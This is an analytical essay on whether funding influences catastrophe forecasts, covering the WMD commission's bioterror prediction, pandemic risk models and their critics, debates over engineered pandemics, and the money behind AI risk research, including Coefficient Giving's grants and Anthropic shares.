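The most quoted forecast came from *World at Risk* (2008), the report of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress set up and the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led. It stated that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) was more likely than not by the end of 2013. The commission considered only biological and nuclear weapons, and thought a biological attack more likely. Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* notes that the forecast drew more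 attention and criticism than the recommendations. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* adds that the report arguably did not substantiate it.

The deadline passed without such an attack. In 2013 someone mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but the letters killed nobody and were not the kind of attack the commission had in mind.

This doesn't prove the commission wrong. If "more likely than not" meant 55%, five quiet years had a 45% chance under the commission's forecast and a 95% chance under a sceptic's forecast of 5%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the sceptic a probability of about 68% (odds of 95 to 45), a real but modest shift. Three quiet five-year periods in a row, up to the end of 2023, would raise that to about 90%. But the commission forecast only the first period, so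 the longer record tests the idea of a continuing 55% risk more than it tests the commission.

The sentence also begins with a condition, so if no attack comes, the commission can say that the world acted. That is harder to argue after its January 2010 report card, in which the commission said the risk had continued to grow and gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. But it gave high marks for some other work, and a lot could have changed in the following four years.

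In 2015 Crystal Boddie and colleagues published another expert survey in *Science*. They asked how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years, and the answers covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. A decade without such an attack would be little evidence against the estimates in the middle but strong evidence against those near 100%, because a forecaster who says 99% expects to be wrong only one time in a hundred. The spread also shows that people who work in or near biosecurity don't all give high estimates. An average of such answers mostly reflects whom the researchers invited.

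### Did the money change anyone's mind?

The main accusation came in 2005 from Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, who argued that officials and experts had deliberately exaggerated the bioterrorist threat for years, and that institutes, conferences and publicists now kept the exaggeration going. The Air Force had faced a similar charge in 1960. Leitenberg pointed to terrorists' poor record with biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, had tried anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s and failed to kill anyone with either.

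The commission did call for more money along with its warnings. In its 2010 report card, it cited an estimate that developing vaccines and drugs against the threats on the government's list would cost $3.4 billion a year, and complained that Congress had provided less than a tenth of that. The commissioners would not have received this money themselves. O'Toole and Inglesby were already warning about bioterrorism in June 2001, when far less money was available, so the later budgets can't have prompted their first warnings.

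Ordinary microbiologists are a better place to look for an effect, because the money reached them suddenly. Early in 2005 more than 750 researchers signed an open letter, organised by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, to the director of the National Institutes of Health, NIAID's parent agency. According to the letter, NIAID awarded 33 grants that mentioned priority bioweapons agents in 1996–2000, and 497 from 2001 until the letter was written. Over the same periods, grants for model microorganisms unrelated to biodefence fell from 490 to 289, and grants for other disease-causing microorganisms fell from 627 to 457.

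The signatories reported these falls as 41% and 27%, but they were comparing five years with about four, so the falls in the yearly averages were closer to a quarter and a tenth. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, replied that biodefence research also helps against natural diseases. Some of the shift may have been relabelling, since a scientist who studies how bacteria invade cells can mention anthrax in a grant application without changing her work much.

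So money probably changed what microbiologists studied, or at least how they described it. To learn whether it also changed what they believed, we would need the same researchers' estimates of the probability of attack before and after they won a biodefence grant, and nobody seems to have asked for these. The letter is weak evidence against influence, because hundreds of people who could have applied for the new money protested in public. But they had their own grants to protect, and they objected to the government's priorities without estimating how large the threat was.

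The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the closest thing to a comparison group. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that biorisk experts gave more than twice the superforecasters' probability that a pathogen would kill over 1% of the population within five years. That gap is much smaller than the eightfold gap for extinction from AI, and it rests on very few experts, since only fourteen completed the first survey and seven the last.

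### The vaccine researcher

Investigators argued that Bruce Ivins, who developed anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, sent the anthrax letters in the hope of rescuing his troubled vaccine programme. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and the Justice Department then named him as the sole culprit. The case against him rested partly on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask he controlled.

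Ivins never stood trial, and his lawyer maintained that he was innocent. In 2011 a National Academies committee that reviewed the science found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but not enough on its own to show where the spores had come from. The committee did not consider the rest of the case or say whether Ivins was guilty.

If the department was right, a man inside the biodefence programme created the evidence that the programme was needed. Forecasters who counted the letters as proof that bioterrorism could happen would have been sincere, and would not have needed a grant to raise their estimates. The only deadly biological attack of the period would also have come from somebody with official access to the agent. NIAID responded to the letters by helping to pay for two national and nine regional high-security laboratories, which gave more people that kind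 of access. Leitenberg thought the government's response had made it easier for biological weapons to spread. If so, the spending may have raised the true risk as well as the estimates.

### The defence of the spending

Defenders of the spending can say that it prevented mass-casualty biological attacks. The commission argued that a country deters bioterrorists by being able to limit the damage, since an attack that kills few people is hardly worth making. This is plausible but hard to test, because a threat that was never large would also produce no attacks. Most countries spent far less than the United States and stockpiled far less vaccine, yet terrorists did not carry out such attacks there instead. American stockpiles can't explain the absence of attacks in countries such as Brazil. The campaign against al-Qaeda might, because it weakened the group everywhere, but the money for that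 came mostly from other budgets.

The case that the spending helped in later epidemics is stronger. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that $1.1 billion of the 2002 bioterrorism money went to preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment and hired staff, though the surge was brief. BARDA, an agency the government later set up to develop medical countermeasures, put $959 million into antibiotics between 2010 and 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. Early biodefence budgets also included $120 million to develop a smallpox vaccine from a weakened virus called MVA. In 2022 American clinics used a vaccine of that type against mpox, a related disease.

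The spending has had mixed results. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* counts 11 products that BioShield added to the national stockpile but describes the program's success as disputed. Despite months of warning, the 2009 H1N1 influenza epidemic peaked before most Americans could get a vaccine, as the commission itself complained.

The benefits of the spending do not make the forecasts more accurate either. A senator who thought the chance of a smallpox attack was one in a thousand could still have voted for better laboratories, because they would also help against influenza, which was certain to return. By 2017 the budget was closer to what such a senator would have supported. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, put all federal health security spending at $12.9 billion, with about 13% for programmes against bioterrorism and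 more than half for general preparedness.

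## Pandemic forecasts used to raise money, and their critics

COVID-19 shifted the argument about preparedness from terrorist attacks to natural outbreaks, and its audience from Congress to international donors. In January 2021 the G20 group of the world's largest economies asked a panel of experts how to finance protection against future pandemics. The panel called for at least $75 billion in extra international funding over five years, or $15 billion a year, according to a G20 summary (2021). About $10 billion a year would go into a new fund, The National (2021) reported.

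In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank put the total need for pandemic preparation at $31.1 billion a year. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a critical review from a project at the University of Leeds, divides this into $26.4 billion for low- and middle-income countries' own preparations and $4.7 billion for international work. Existing aid was supposed to cover a quarter of the international part, leaving about $3.5 billion. Another $7 billion would help countries that couldn't pay for their own share, so donors would have to find $10.5 billion in new aid.

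The agencies reached these sums by adding up what laboratories, disease surveillance and vaccine supply seemed to lack, not by calculating from the probability of a pandemic. They used the probability as the reason to pay soon. The best-known estimate came from Metabiota, a company that modelled epidemics, and the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank, publicised it in August 2021. CGD's *The Next Pandemic Could Come Soon and Be Deadlier* (2021) gave a 2.5–3.3% chance each year of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, or 47–57% within 25 years. In the same post, CGD said new global funding was long overdue.

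The people involved knew each other well. CGD had helped staff the G20 panel, and the chairman of CGD's board, the economist Lawrence Summers, was one of the panel's three co-chairs. Metabiota's analysis of past outbreaks was an annex to the panel's report. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, later absorbed Metabiota and used the estimate in its marketing. Ginkgo Biosecurity's *Will there be another pandemic in our lifetime?* converts a 2% annual risk into a 78% chance over 75 years, then recommends the company's monitoring tools. The modellers and their publisher therefore both had reasons to welcome a high number, but we can't tell from this whether they produced one.

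### From simulated outbreaks to a probability

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) set out the method in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They modelled influenza and coronaviruses together, and Ebola-like viruses separately. Six of the seven researchers worked for Ginkgo, and Norway's aid agency helped to pay for the study.

Each simulated outbreak starts when an animal virus first infects a person. The modellers based the timing on past outbreaks, with 5 to 135 years between influenza pandemics and up to four events a year for coronaviruses like SARS. They used maps of animal hosts to help choose the locations. Then they gave each virus randomly drawn properties, such as how easily it spreads and what share of infected people it kills, and simulated its spread around the world until transmission stopped. The simulations include air travel,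 vaccines and control measures.

Two of their examples show how small differences between outbreaks can together produce very different death tolls. A virus that starts in Canada infects 686 million people and kills 12.3 million, while one that starts in Turkey infects 1.8 billion and kills 83.3 million. Without control measures, each case of either virus infects about 1.7 others. Control measures reduce this to 0.99 for the first virus, so its outbreak shrinks, but only to 1.05 for the second. The second virus is also more lethal, killing 4.5% of the people it infects instead of 1.7%.

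The simulations form an event catalogue covering 100,000 versions of next year. To calculate probabilities, the modellers ranked the years by deaths and counted how many reached a given toll. If 4,200 of the 100,000 years have at least 10 million deaths, the annual probability of such a toll is 4.2%. Repeating this for every possible toll gives an exceedance curve, which insurers also use for earthquakes and floods. For longer periods, the modellers subtracted the probability that no year reaches the toll from 1. Like the calculation for Lugar's forecasts, this assumes that the risk is constant and the years are independent. The table gives the results for influenza and coronaviruses.

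| Deaths worldwide | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 48% | 80% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 35% | 66% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% |

In *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), the G20 High Level Independent Panel wrote that there was "every likelihood" of another pandemic within a decade. That is a stronger claim than the model supports, since it gives about an even chance even for a pandemic with a million deaths, far fewer than COVID-19 caused.

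### Which inputs matter most

Madhav and colleagues write that three inputs strongly influence the size of an outbreak: how soon control measures begin, how soon vaccines arrive, and how many people each case infects at the start. This appears to conflict with their table of results, which supports only the last. The table reports the correlation between each input and the number of infections, on a scale from −1 to 1, after allowing for the other inputs. The correlation is 0.41 for the initial infection rate, 0.18 for the infection rate after control measures, 0.002 for the timing of control measures and −0.05 for the timing of vaccines. The last two are not distinguishable from zero.

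The test also left out lethality and how often outbreaks begin, which must both matter a great deal. It counted infections, but the same number of infections will cause twice as many deaths when a virus kills twice as large a share of the people it infects. If influenza pandemics started half as often, their contribution to the annual probability would fall by roughly half, and the evidence on their frequency consists of a few events per century.

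Outsiders can't vary these inputs because Ginkgo treats most of the code and data as commercial secrets. The published confidence intervals don't help much either. The modellers acknowledge that these cover only random variation from sampling the catalogue and leave out uncertainty about the model itself.

### Was the estimate too high?

The modellers compared the risk to a coin toss, though they could have announced a more frightening figure. Their 2023 paper slightly lowered the estimated annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, to 2–3%, or 40–53% over 25 years. That estimate uses reported deaths, of which COVID-19 had about 6.5 million by the end of 2022. The model can also count unreported deaths, and Madhav and colleagues thought the virus had directly killed 11–12 million people in 2020 and 2021 alone. With unreported deaths included, the nearest row of the table is 10 million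 deaths, which has a 66% chance over 25 years.

A crude estimate from history is somewhat lower. Since 1900, two respiratory pandemics, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, have killed at least as large a share of humanity as COVID-19's reported toll. Two events in 123 years is 1.6% a year, or about one chance in three over 25 years. With so few events, the true rate could easily be half or double that.

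University researchers led by Marco Marani made an even lower estimate. They used epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and expected one as intense as COVID-19 about every 129 years, or an 18% chance over 25 years. Airfinity, another company that sells health forecasts, gave a higher estimate of 27.5% over ten years, or about 3.2% a year, in *A strong pandemic defence system could reduce the chance of another COVID* (2023). It said strong defences could cut the ten-year risk to 8%.

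Two companies that sell forecasts gave annual figures of 2–3% and 3.2%, while the academics' figure was 0.8%. Three studies are too few to establish a funding effect, though the gap looks like one. The studies also differ in method, since Marani's team measured deaths relative to population and duration and used data from before modern air travel.

### What REPPARE got right and wrong

REPPARE's funder, the Brownstone Institute, had the opposite preference. The writer Jeffrey Tucker founded the institute in 2021, and it campaigns against lockdowns and similar restrictions. It also publicises REPPARE's research, for instance in *REPPARE Progress* (2024). REPPARE's main accusation, made at length in its *Rational policy over panic* (2024), is that the international agencies misread their own sources on how fast pandemic risk is rising.

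REPPARE has a strong case on the trend in outbreaks. Doctors in 1960 had no PCR tests or gene sequencing, so they would have missed many small outbreaks that doctors now record. One paper that Madhav and colleagues cite for a rising trend found a peak in the 1980s, followed by a decline. A paper by Metabiota's own team reported that deaths from outbreaks were growing exponentially, but two Ebola outbreaks in the 2010s account for that growth. Excluding Ebola, deaths fell over the 15 years before 2020.

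This weakens the agencies' claim that the risk is rising more than it weakens the 2–3% estimate. Madhav and colleagues took the timing of influenza pandemics from a long historical record. Their 25-year figure assumes that the risk stays constant, so someone could reject the upward trend and still accept their estimate of roughly even odds over that period.

REPPARE's criticism of the model's largest pandemics is also partly right. In the model, influenza and coronaviruses kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, more than tuberculosis does. Events with over 50 million deaths account for 68% of these deaths, and the only known event of that size is the 1918 influenza pandemic, when its toll is scaled up to today's population. Most of its victims probably died of bacterial infections that followed the influenza, and antibiotics would now save many such patients. Removing every simulated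 year with 100 million deaths or more would cut the average by nearly half, but it would only lower the annual chance of at least 10 million deaths from 4.2% to 3.6%.

The Leeds group accuses others of misreading sources, but it also made two mistakes that make the model look less credible than it is. In *Closing the Deal?*, von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026) claimed that bacterial outbreaks such as medieval plague account for most of the model's estimate, but the modellers simulated only viruses. In its 2024 review, REPPARE wrote that the model's death rate is highest among people aged 20–39. That group has the most deaths, but only because it is so large. Its death rate is 3 per 10,000 a year, compared with 15 among people over 80.

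The dispute about cost is harder to settle. The G20 panel's 2025 report relied on a study by the economist Rachel Glennerster and colleagues, which put expected losses from pandemics at about $700 billion a year. Von Agris and colleagues object that the study values an 80-year-old's life the same as a child's, and counts economic damage from lockdowns as though every future pandemic would bring them. These objections are reasonable, but Glennerster's team also assumed that a pandemic like COVID-19 would come only once in 105 years, about a third to half as often as Metabiota's modellers estimated, and still argued for heavy investment.

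If losses are $700 billion a year, spending $31.1 billion would pay for itself by preventing 4.4% of them. If the true losses were a quarter as large, it would have to prevent nearly 18%. The case for the spending therefore depends at least as much on whether the programmes would work, which REPPARE doubts, as on the probability of a pandemic.

It is hard to tell whether either side's money changed its conclusions. Dean Jamison, a health economist who helped build the model, had argued for years that people underestimate pandemics. Brownstone presumably chose a team whose views it liked. Funders choosing people who already agreed with them would explain both cases, and nobody has estimates that either team made before it received its funding.

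### What the forecasts raised

The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, started in 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. Two years later it sought at least $2 billion more. Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reported that a pledging event in Brazil had brought new pledges to $982 million.

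By June 2026 the fund had nearly $3 billion in pledges from 28 contributors, according to the *Pandemic Fund Factsheet* (2026). The G20 panel had wanted about $10 billion a year for such a fund, or about $35 billion over the three and a half years since the fund's launch, and donors had pledged less than a tenth of that.

The fund prefers to quote its portfolio of $11.5 billion, of which only $1.4 billion is its own grants. Another $4.0 billion comes from the recipient countries' budgets and $6.1 billion from other international sources. The fund says its grants "unlocked" the other $10.1 billion, but some of that would probably have gone to health projects anyway.

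People kept quoting the forecast after the fundraising campaign ended. In UC Davis Health's *Notable quotes*, the hospital's chief of infectious diseases put the annual chance of "a pandemic" at 2–3% and the 25-year chance at 47–57%. The quote combines the newer annual range with the older 25-year one and omits the condition that the pandemic be as bad as COVID-19. He credited the figures to CGD, so a reader wouldn't learn that they came from a company that sells pandemic forecasts.

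### Engineered pandemics

Madhav and colleagues left out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, the dangers behind Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Ord reached that figure by judgement rather than simulation. In *The Precipice* he described dangerous pathogens escaping from laboratories, the Soviet weapons programme, Aum Shinrikyo's attacks and the falling cost of biotechnology. He also pointed out that the international office supporting the ban on biological weapons had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

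David Thorstad argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks* that evidence of this kind doesn't support a figure as high as 1 in 30. It makes a terrible outbreak plausible, but to cause human extinction, a pathogen would have to be extremely contagious, kill nearly everyone it infected, and reach remote islands and people in isolation while governments were trying to stop it. Very few of the people capable of building such a pathogen would want to kill everyone. Thorstad thinks anyone who proposes a high probability has to argue for these steps, and that Ord hasn't.

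Ord could answer that his figure also covers collapses without recovery. But then he would need to show that the survivors would never rebuild, and the history of accidents and weapons programmes doesn't show that. Thorstad is right about this gap, which leaves Ord's figure unsupported but doesn't prove that the true risk is tiny.

Thorstad also appeals to doubts among experts, but his evidence is thin. The views of a few sceptical specialists don't show what their field as a whole thinks, and nobody has surveyed a representative sample of biologists about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the few biorisk experts gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100, compared with 0.01% for superforecasters. The experts' estimate was well below Ord's, though his covers more outcomes, but they did not dismiss the danger. They put the chance that an engineered pathogen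 would kill more than a tenth of humanity at 3%, close to Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe.

Biosecurity researchers often keep their worst scenarios to themselves, because a detailed account of how a pathogen could kill billions might help somebody make that pathogen. This is a sensible, if unusual, reason for leaving such estimates unexplained, but sceptics then can't check the unpublished reasoning.

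The two men's funding doesn't predict their disagreement. Ord wrote *The Precipice* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Thorstad worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Open Philanthropy, which worried about engineered pandemics, funded both institutes. The men's relationships to the effective altruism movement predict their disagreement a little better, because Ord helped found the movement, which treats these risks as a priority, and Thorstad is known as one of its critics. But Thorstad was already criticising the movement's risk estimates while its largest donor funded his institute, and he continued after moving to Vanderbilt University.

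## Coefficient Giving and the money behind AI risk research

Ord and Thorstad disagreed about engineered pandemics while the same donors were paying for both their institutes. The donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give mainly through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, advises them and a growing number of other donors. It is the largest philanthropic funder of research on AI risk, so if grants push AI estimates up, one would expect to see the effect among its grantees. It also pays for malaria nets, vaccines and campaigns for farm animals, so its staff have to compare causes that have little in common, and a catastrophe estimate can affect which ones get money.

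### From a probability to a grant

Suppose a grantmaker is considering a $10 million grant to an AI safety group and believes the work would cut the risk of human extinction from AI by 0.01% of its present level. If the risk is 10%, it would fall to 9.999%. With 8 billion people alive, the grant would save

8,000,000,000 × 10% × 0.01% = 80,000 lives

in expectation, or one life for every $125. "In expectation" matters here, because the grant would almost certainly save nobody, and the 80,000 is an average that includes a tiny chance of saving everyone.

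The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities. Some of the people listed were estimating existential catastrophe, or a different time span, so their rows are only illustrations.

| Risk from AI | Who gives roughly this figure | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Shlegeris | 400,000 | $25 |
| 10% | Ord | 80,000 | $125 |
| 3% | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 24,000 | about $420 |
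| 1% | – | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | about 3,000 | about $3,300 |
| 0.1% | – | 800 | $12,500 |
| 0.05% | Fodor | 400 | $25,000 |

The usual comparison is with charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) reports that these programmes saved a life for an average of $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) to $5,500 (mosquito nets) in 2022–2024. The AI grant matches these costs if the risk is between 0.23% and 0.36%. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should fund the AI group if the risk is above that range and buy nets if it is below. The superforecasters' median estimate is almost exactly at the break-even point.

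Raising an estimate therefore helps a fundraiser most between 0.1% and 1%, where it turns a bad grant into a good one. Going from 10% to 50% cuts the cost per life from $125 to $25, but this helps very little because at $125 the AI grant was already 28 times cheaper than the best of GiveWell's programmes. If researchers do inflate their estimates to keep their funding, we should look for it among people who privately believe 0.1% and say 1%. People who say 50% face most of the accusations, although by this calculation they have the least to gain from exaggerating.

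The one exception is a donor who has already decided to spend on preventing catastrophes. That donor will compare AI with engineered pandemics, not with mosquito nets, so raising the estimate of AI risk from 10% to 50% could still change where the money goes.

The calculation also depends on the assumed 0.01% reduction in risk, which gets much less attention. Nobody has measured how much $10 million of research reduces the risk of extinction. If the true reduction is 0.0001%, saving a life costs $12,500 even when the risk is 10%. Doubling the claimed reduction helps an applicant exactly as much as doubling the risk, and claims in a grant proposal are less public than claims in an interview.

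Governments can make a similar calculation with the value they put on a life. The economist Chad Jones's paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* uses the American figure of about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million per person, which no country could pay, so here too the estimate stops affecting how much to spend once it is high enough.

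Coefficient Giving's explanation for taking up AI doesn't rely on a high probability of catastrophe. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early case was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". He was recalling this a decade later, and he says he was a bit sceptical about AI risk when he joined. But his account fits the arithmetic, in which even a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify funding the work.

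### What changes when future generations count

Thorstad shows that in a simple model, a higher risk estimate makes no difference to the value of reducing the risk, even for someone who cares about everyone who might ever live, as many people in this field do.

Call the value of one century of human life v, and suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, including this one. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r, because humanity can expect to last 1/r centuries. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f prevents extinction with probability f × r. Multiplying the two gives

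f × r × v/r = f × v

and r has dropped out. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk was 20% or 2%. The greater danger and the shorter future cancel out.

The pessimist's case for funding risk reduction weakens further if money cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points rather than a fixed fraction. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.05 centuries if the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries if it is 2%. Thorstad also considers the case where each century is worth more than the last, since later generations may be larger and better off. If value grows steadily, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.5 centuries at 20% risk and 50 centuries at 0.2%.

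The way out is what Thorstad calls the time of perils, a period of high risk that ends. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century for ever after, then by his formula cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity probably won't survive to see the safe period. If it lasts two centuries but the risk is 2% a century instead of 20%, the cut is worth about 2 centuries.

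So a high estimate helps a fundraiser who counts future people only if she is also optimistic about the period after the next century or two. Ord combines a high estimate with this optimism. Thorstad thinks the optimistic view is probably false, but the incentive depends only on whether donors find it plausible. None of this changes the table above for donors who count only people alive today.

### How honest rankings favour overestimates

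A funder can end up paying for work on overestimated dangers even if nobody exaggerates on purpose. Suppose the true probability is 0.25% for threat A and 1% for threat B. An honest analyst estimates A at 2%, eight times too high, and B at 1.1%, which is almost right. The funder then funds work on A because it looks more likely. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

In 2026 titotal, the blogger quoted earlier on the framing of survey questions, published a simulation of how large the effect might be for existential risks. The simulation gives each of a hundred threats a true probability, with tiny risks far more common than large ones. An analyst then estimates each probability with a random error, and about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the true value. In one run the analyst estimated the top-ranked threat at 6.64% when its true probability was 0.00002%.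 Over thousands of runs, the analyst typically overestimated the top-ranked threat by a factor of about 60,000. With only ten threats, the factor was about 1,000.

The curse also pushes the least understood causes up the rankings. When estimates were off by about a factor of 10 for the well-studied half of the threats and about a factor of 100 for the speculative half, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one. It was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord ranks AI far above nuclear war, but he has far less history to go on for AI.

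I would not take the factor of 60,000 seriously, and titotal warns against it. The size of the correction depends on the true probabilities, which the simulation has to assume. Under its default settings, there is only about a one in a thousand chance that any of the hundred threats has a true probability above 1%, so almost any estimate above 1% must be a mistake. Someone who thinks a few technologies might be dangerous would start from different assumptions and get a much smaller correction.

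The simulation also produces a different winner in nearly every run, whereas real lists keep putting AI, pandemics and nuclear war near the top. According to titotal, real lists agree because their writers influence one another and so share errors. That may be true, but the writers would also agree if they shared a sound argument.

The direction of the effect is much harder to dispute than its size. GiveWell allowed for the effect when it cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about 8, because so much of the evidence came from one trial. titotal looked for anyone who discounts catastrophe estimates in the same way and found nobody.

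### Where the money goes

Critics most often quote a total from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on AI risk. The White House adviser David Sacks was using that figure to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. By October 2026, her total had reached $2.879 billion.

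That figure adds together past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future spending. Including transfers counts some dollars twice. If a donor gives $10 million to an intermediary, which passes $8 million on to a research group, the two payments add up to $18 million, although the donor gave only $10 million. The projections count money that nobody has spent yet.

The size of her total is still believable. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Those three years add up to over $1.5 billion from one funder, though the 2026 figure is partly a projection. Ord's *The Precipice* put worldwide spending on reducing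 AI risk in 2020 at $10–50 million. He gave his 10% estimate when the field had very little money, so the later growth in funding can't have produced it.

The funder named these among its recent AI grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, for research on making AI systems do what people intend |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Research on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy |
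| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Data and tests that track AI progress |
| An institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to begin with | Drawing leading mathematicians into AI safety |

All four of these would find it harder to raise money if donors stopped believing in the danger, though none exists mainly to publish catastrophe estimates or to frighten the public. Staff approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after their first conversation with him, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This leaves less time to check whether an applicant's figures are sound.

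Other funders are much smaller. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes a nonprofit that gave about $30 million in 2025 and had bought shares in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Coefficient Giving depends less on Moskovitz and Tuna than it used to. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) says that the organization directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and that more than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, which still leaves up to four-fifths from Moskovitz and Tuna.

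*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, lists a lack of feedback loops among the sector's problems. A malaria charity can count how many children died, but an AI safety group that has halved the risk of extinction looks much the same from outside as one that has done nothing useful. Funders of AI safety groups therefore have to go by reputation and argument.

### The Anthropic shares

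Moskovitz was also one of the first investors in Anthropic, and the most elaborate accusation against the funder is based on that investment. On 14 September 2026 Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), called for a Congressional investigation into what he named the Anthropic Network. His argument is roughly as follows. Good Ventures' Anthropic stock rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and now makes up most of its portfolio. Good Ventures funds organisations that warn about AI, including one that gives grants to journalists. It also supports organisations that fund METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed as an outside evaluator. When Anthropic grows, there is more money for warnings, the warnings create demand for regulation, and Anthropic and METR both benefit.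 Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

Public filings can't yet confirm Bass's figures. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* gives only totals, most recently for the year to June 2024, when the foundation had net assets of $7.76 billion. That is oddly close to Bass's figure for the Anthropic stock alone two years later, which may be a coincidence but is a good reason to want the holdings listed separately. Kindora, a company that sells information about grantmakers, draws on a later filing and shows $10.1 billion without explaining what the number measures. If it is the foundation's total assets, and Bass is right about the stock, Anthropic would make up about three-quarters of them.

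The 15-fold growth he describes by the summer is believable, even allowing for new shares that diluted the early investors. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it joined the stock market in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion, a 24-fold increase. The New York Times also expected the stake to be worth billions, in an article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

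The payroll claim is wrong as stated. A donor's dividends and share sales are not payments from Anthropic, and the donor could sell the shares tomorrow and keep funding the same people. Even in Bass's version, the link to METR is indirect. When Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, one of its harshest critics in the AI safety community wrote that METR had mostly tried to avoid the funder's money because of possible conflicts of interest.

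Bass makes a stronger argument when he says that a boom in AI shares pays for more warnings whether or not AI has become more dangerous. Without alleging a conspiracy, Stan (2026) similarly argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth, which would be a case of filtering.

It's less clear that the shares give anyone a reason to want high estimates. Frightened voters might demand rules that protect Anthropic from competitors, as Bass believes, or rules that stop it from training its next model. An owner of $7.7 billion in stock has at least as much reason to keep the public calm. Some people who worry about AI accuse the funder of doing so, saying that its stake in Anthropic and its staff's friendships there make it reluctant to support anyone who wants to halt the companies. Critics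 therefore cite the same shares to argue both that the funder pays for alarm and that it suppresses it. The shares are weak evidence for either accusation without a comparison of what the funder supported before and after they rose sharply in value.

Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because better AI both raises Anthropic's value and gives people legitimate reasons to worry. Money and catastrophe estimates would then rise together without either causing the other. Coefficient Giving attributes its faster spending to several things, including rapid progress in AI and the revenue growth of AI companies.

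Berger told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz has said publicly that he worries AI is advancing too fast for society to control, and that he and Tuna invested to promote safety. Such statements are weak evidence on their own, given how badly the court experts in Murrie's experiment judged their own neutrality. The grantees' conduct is more informative, and several of them regularly criticise the leading AI companies, including Anthropic.

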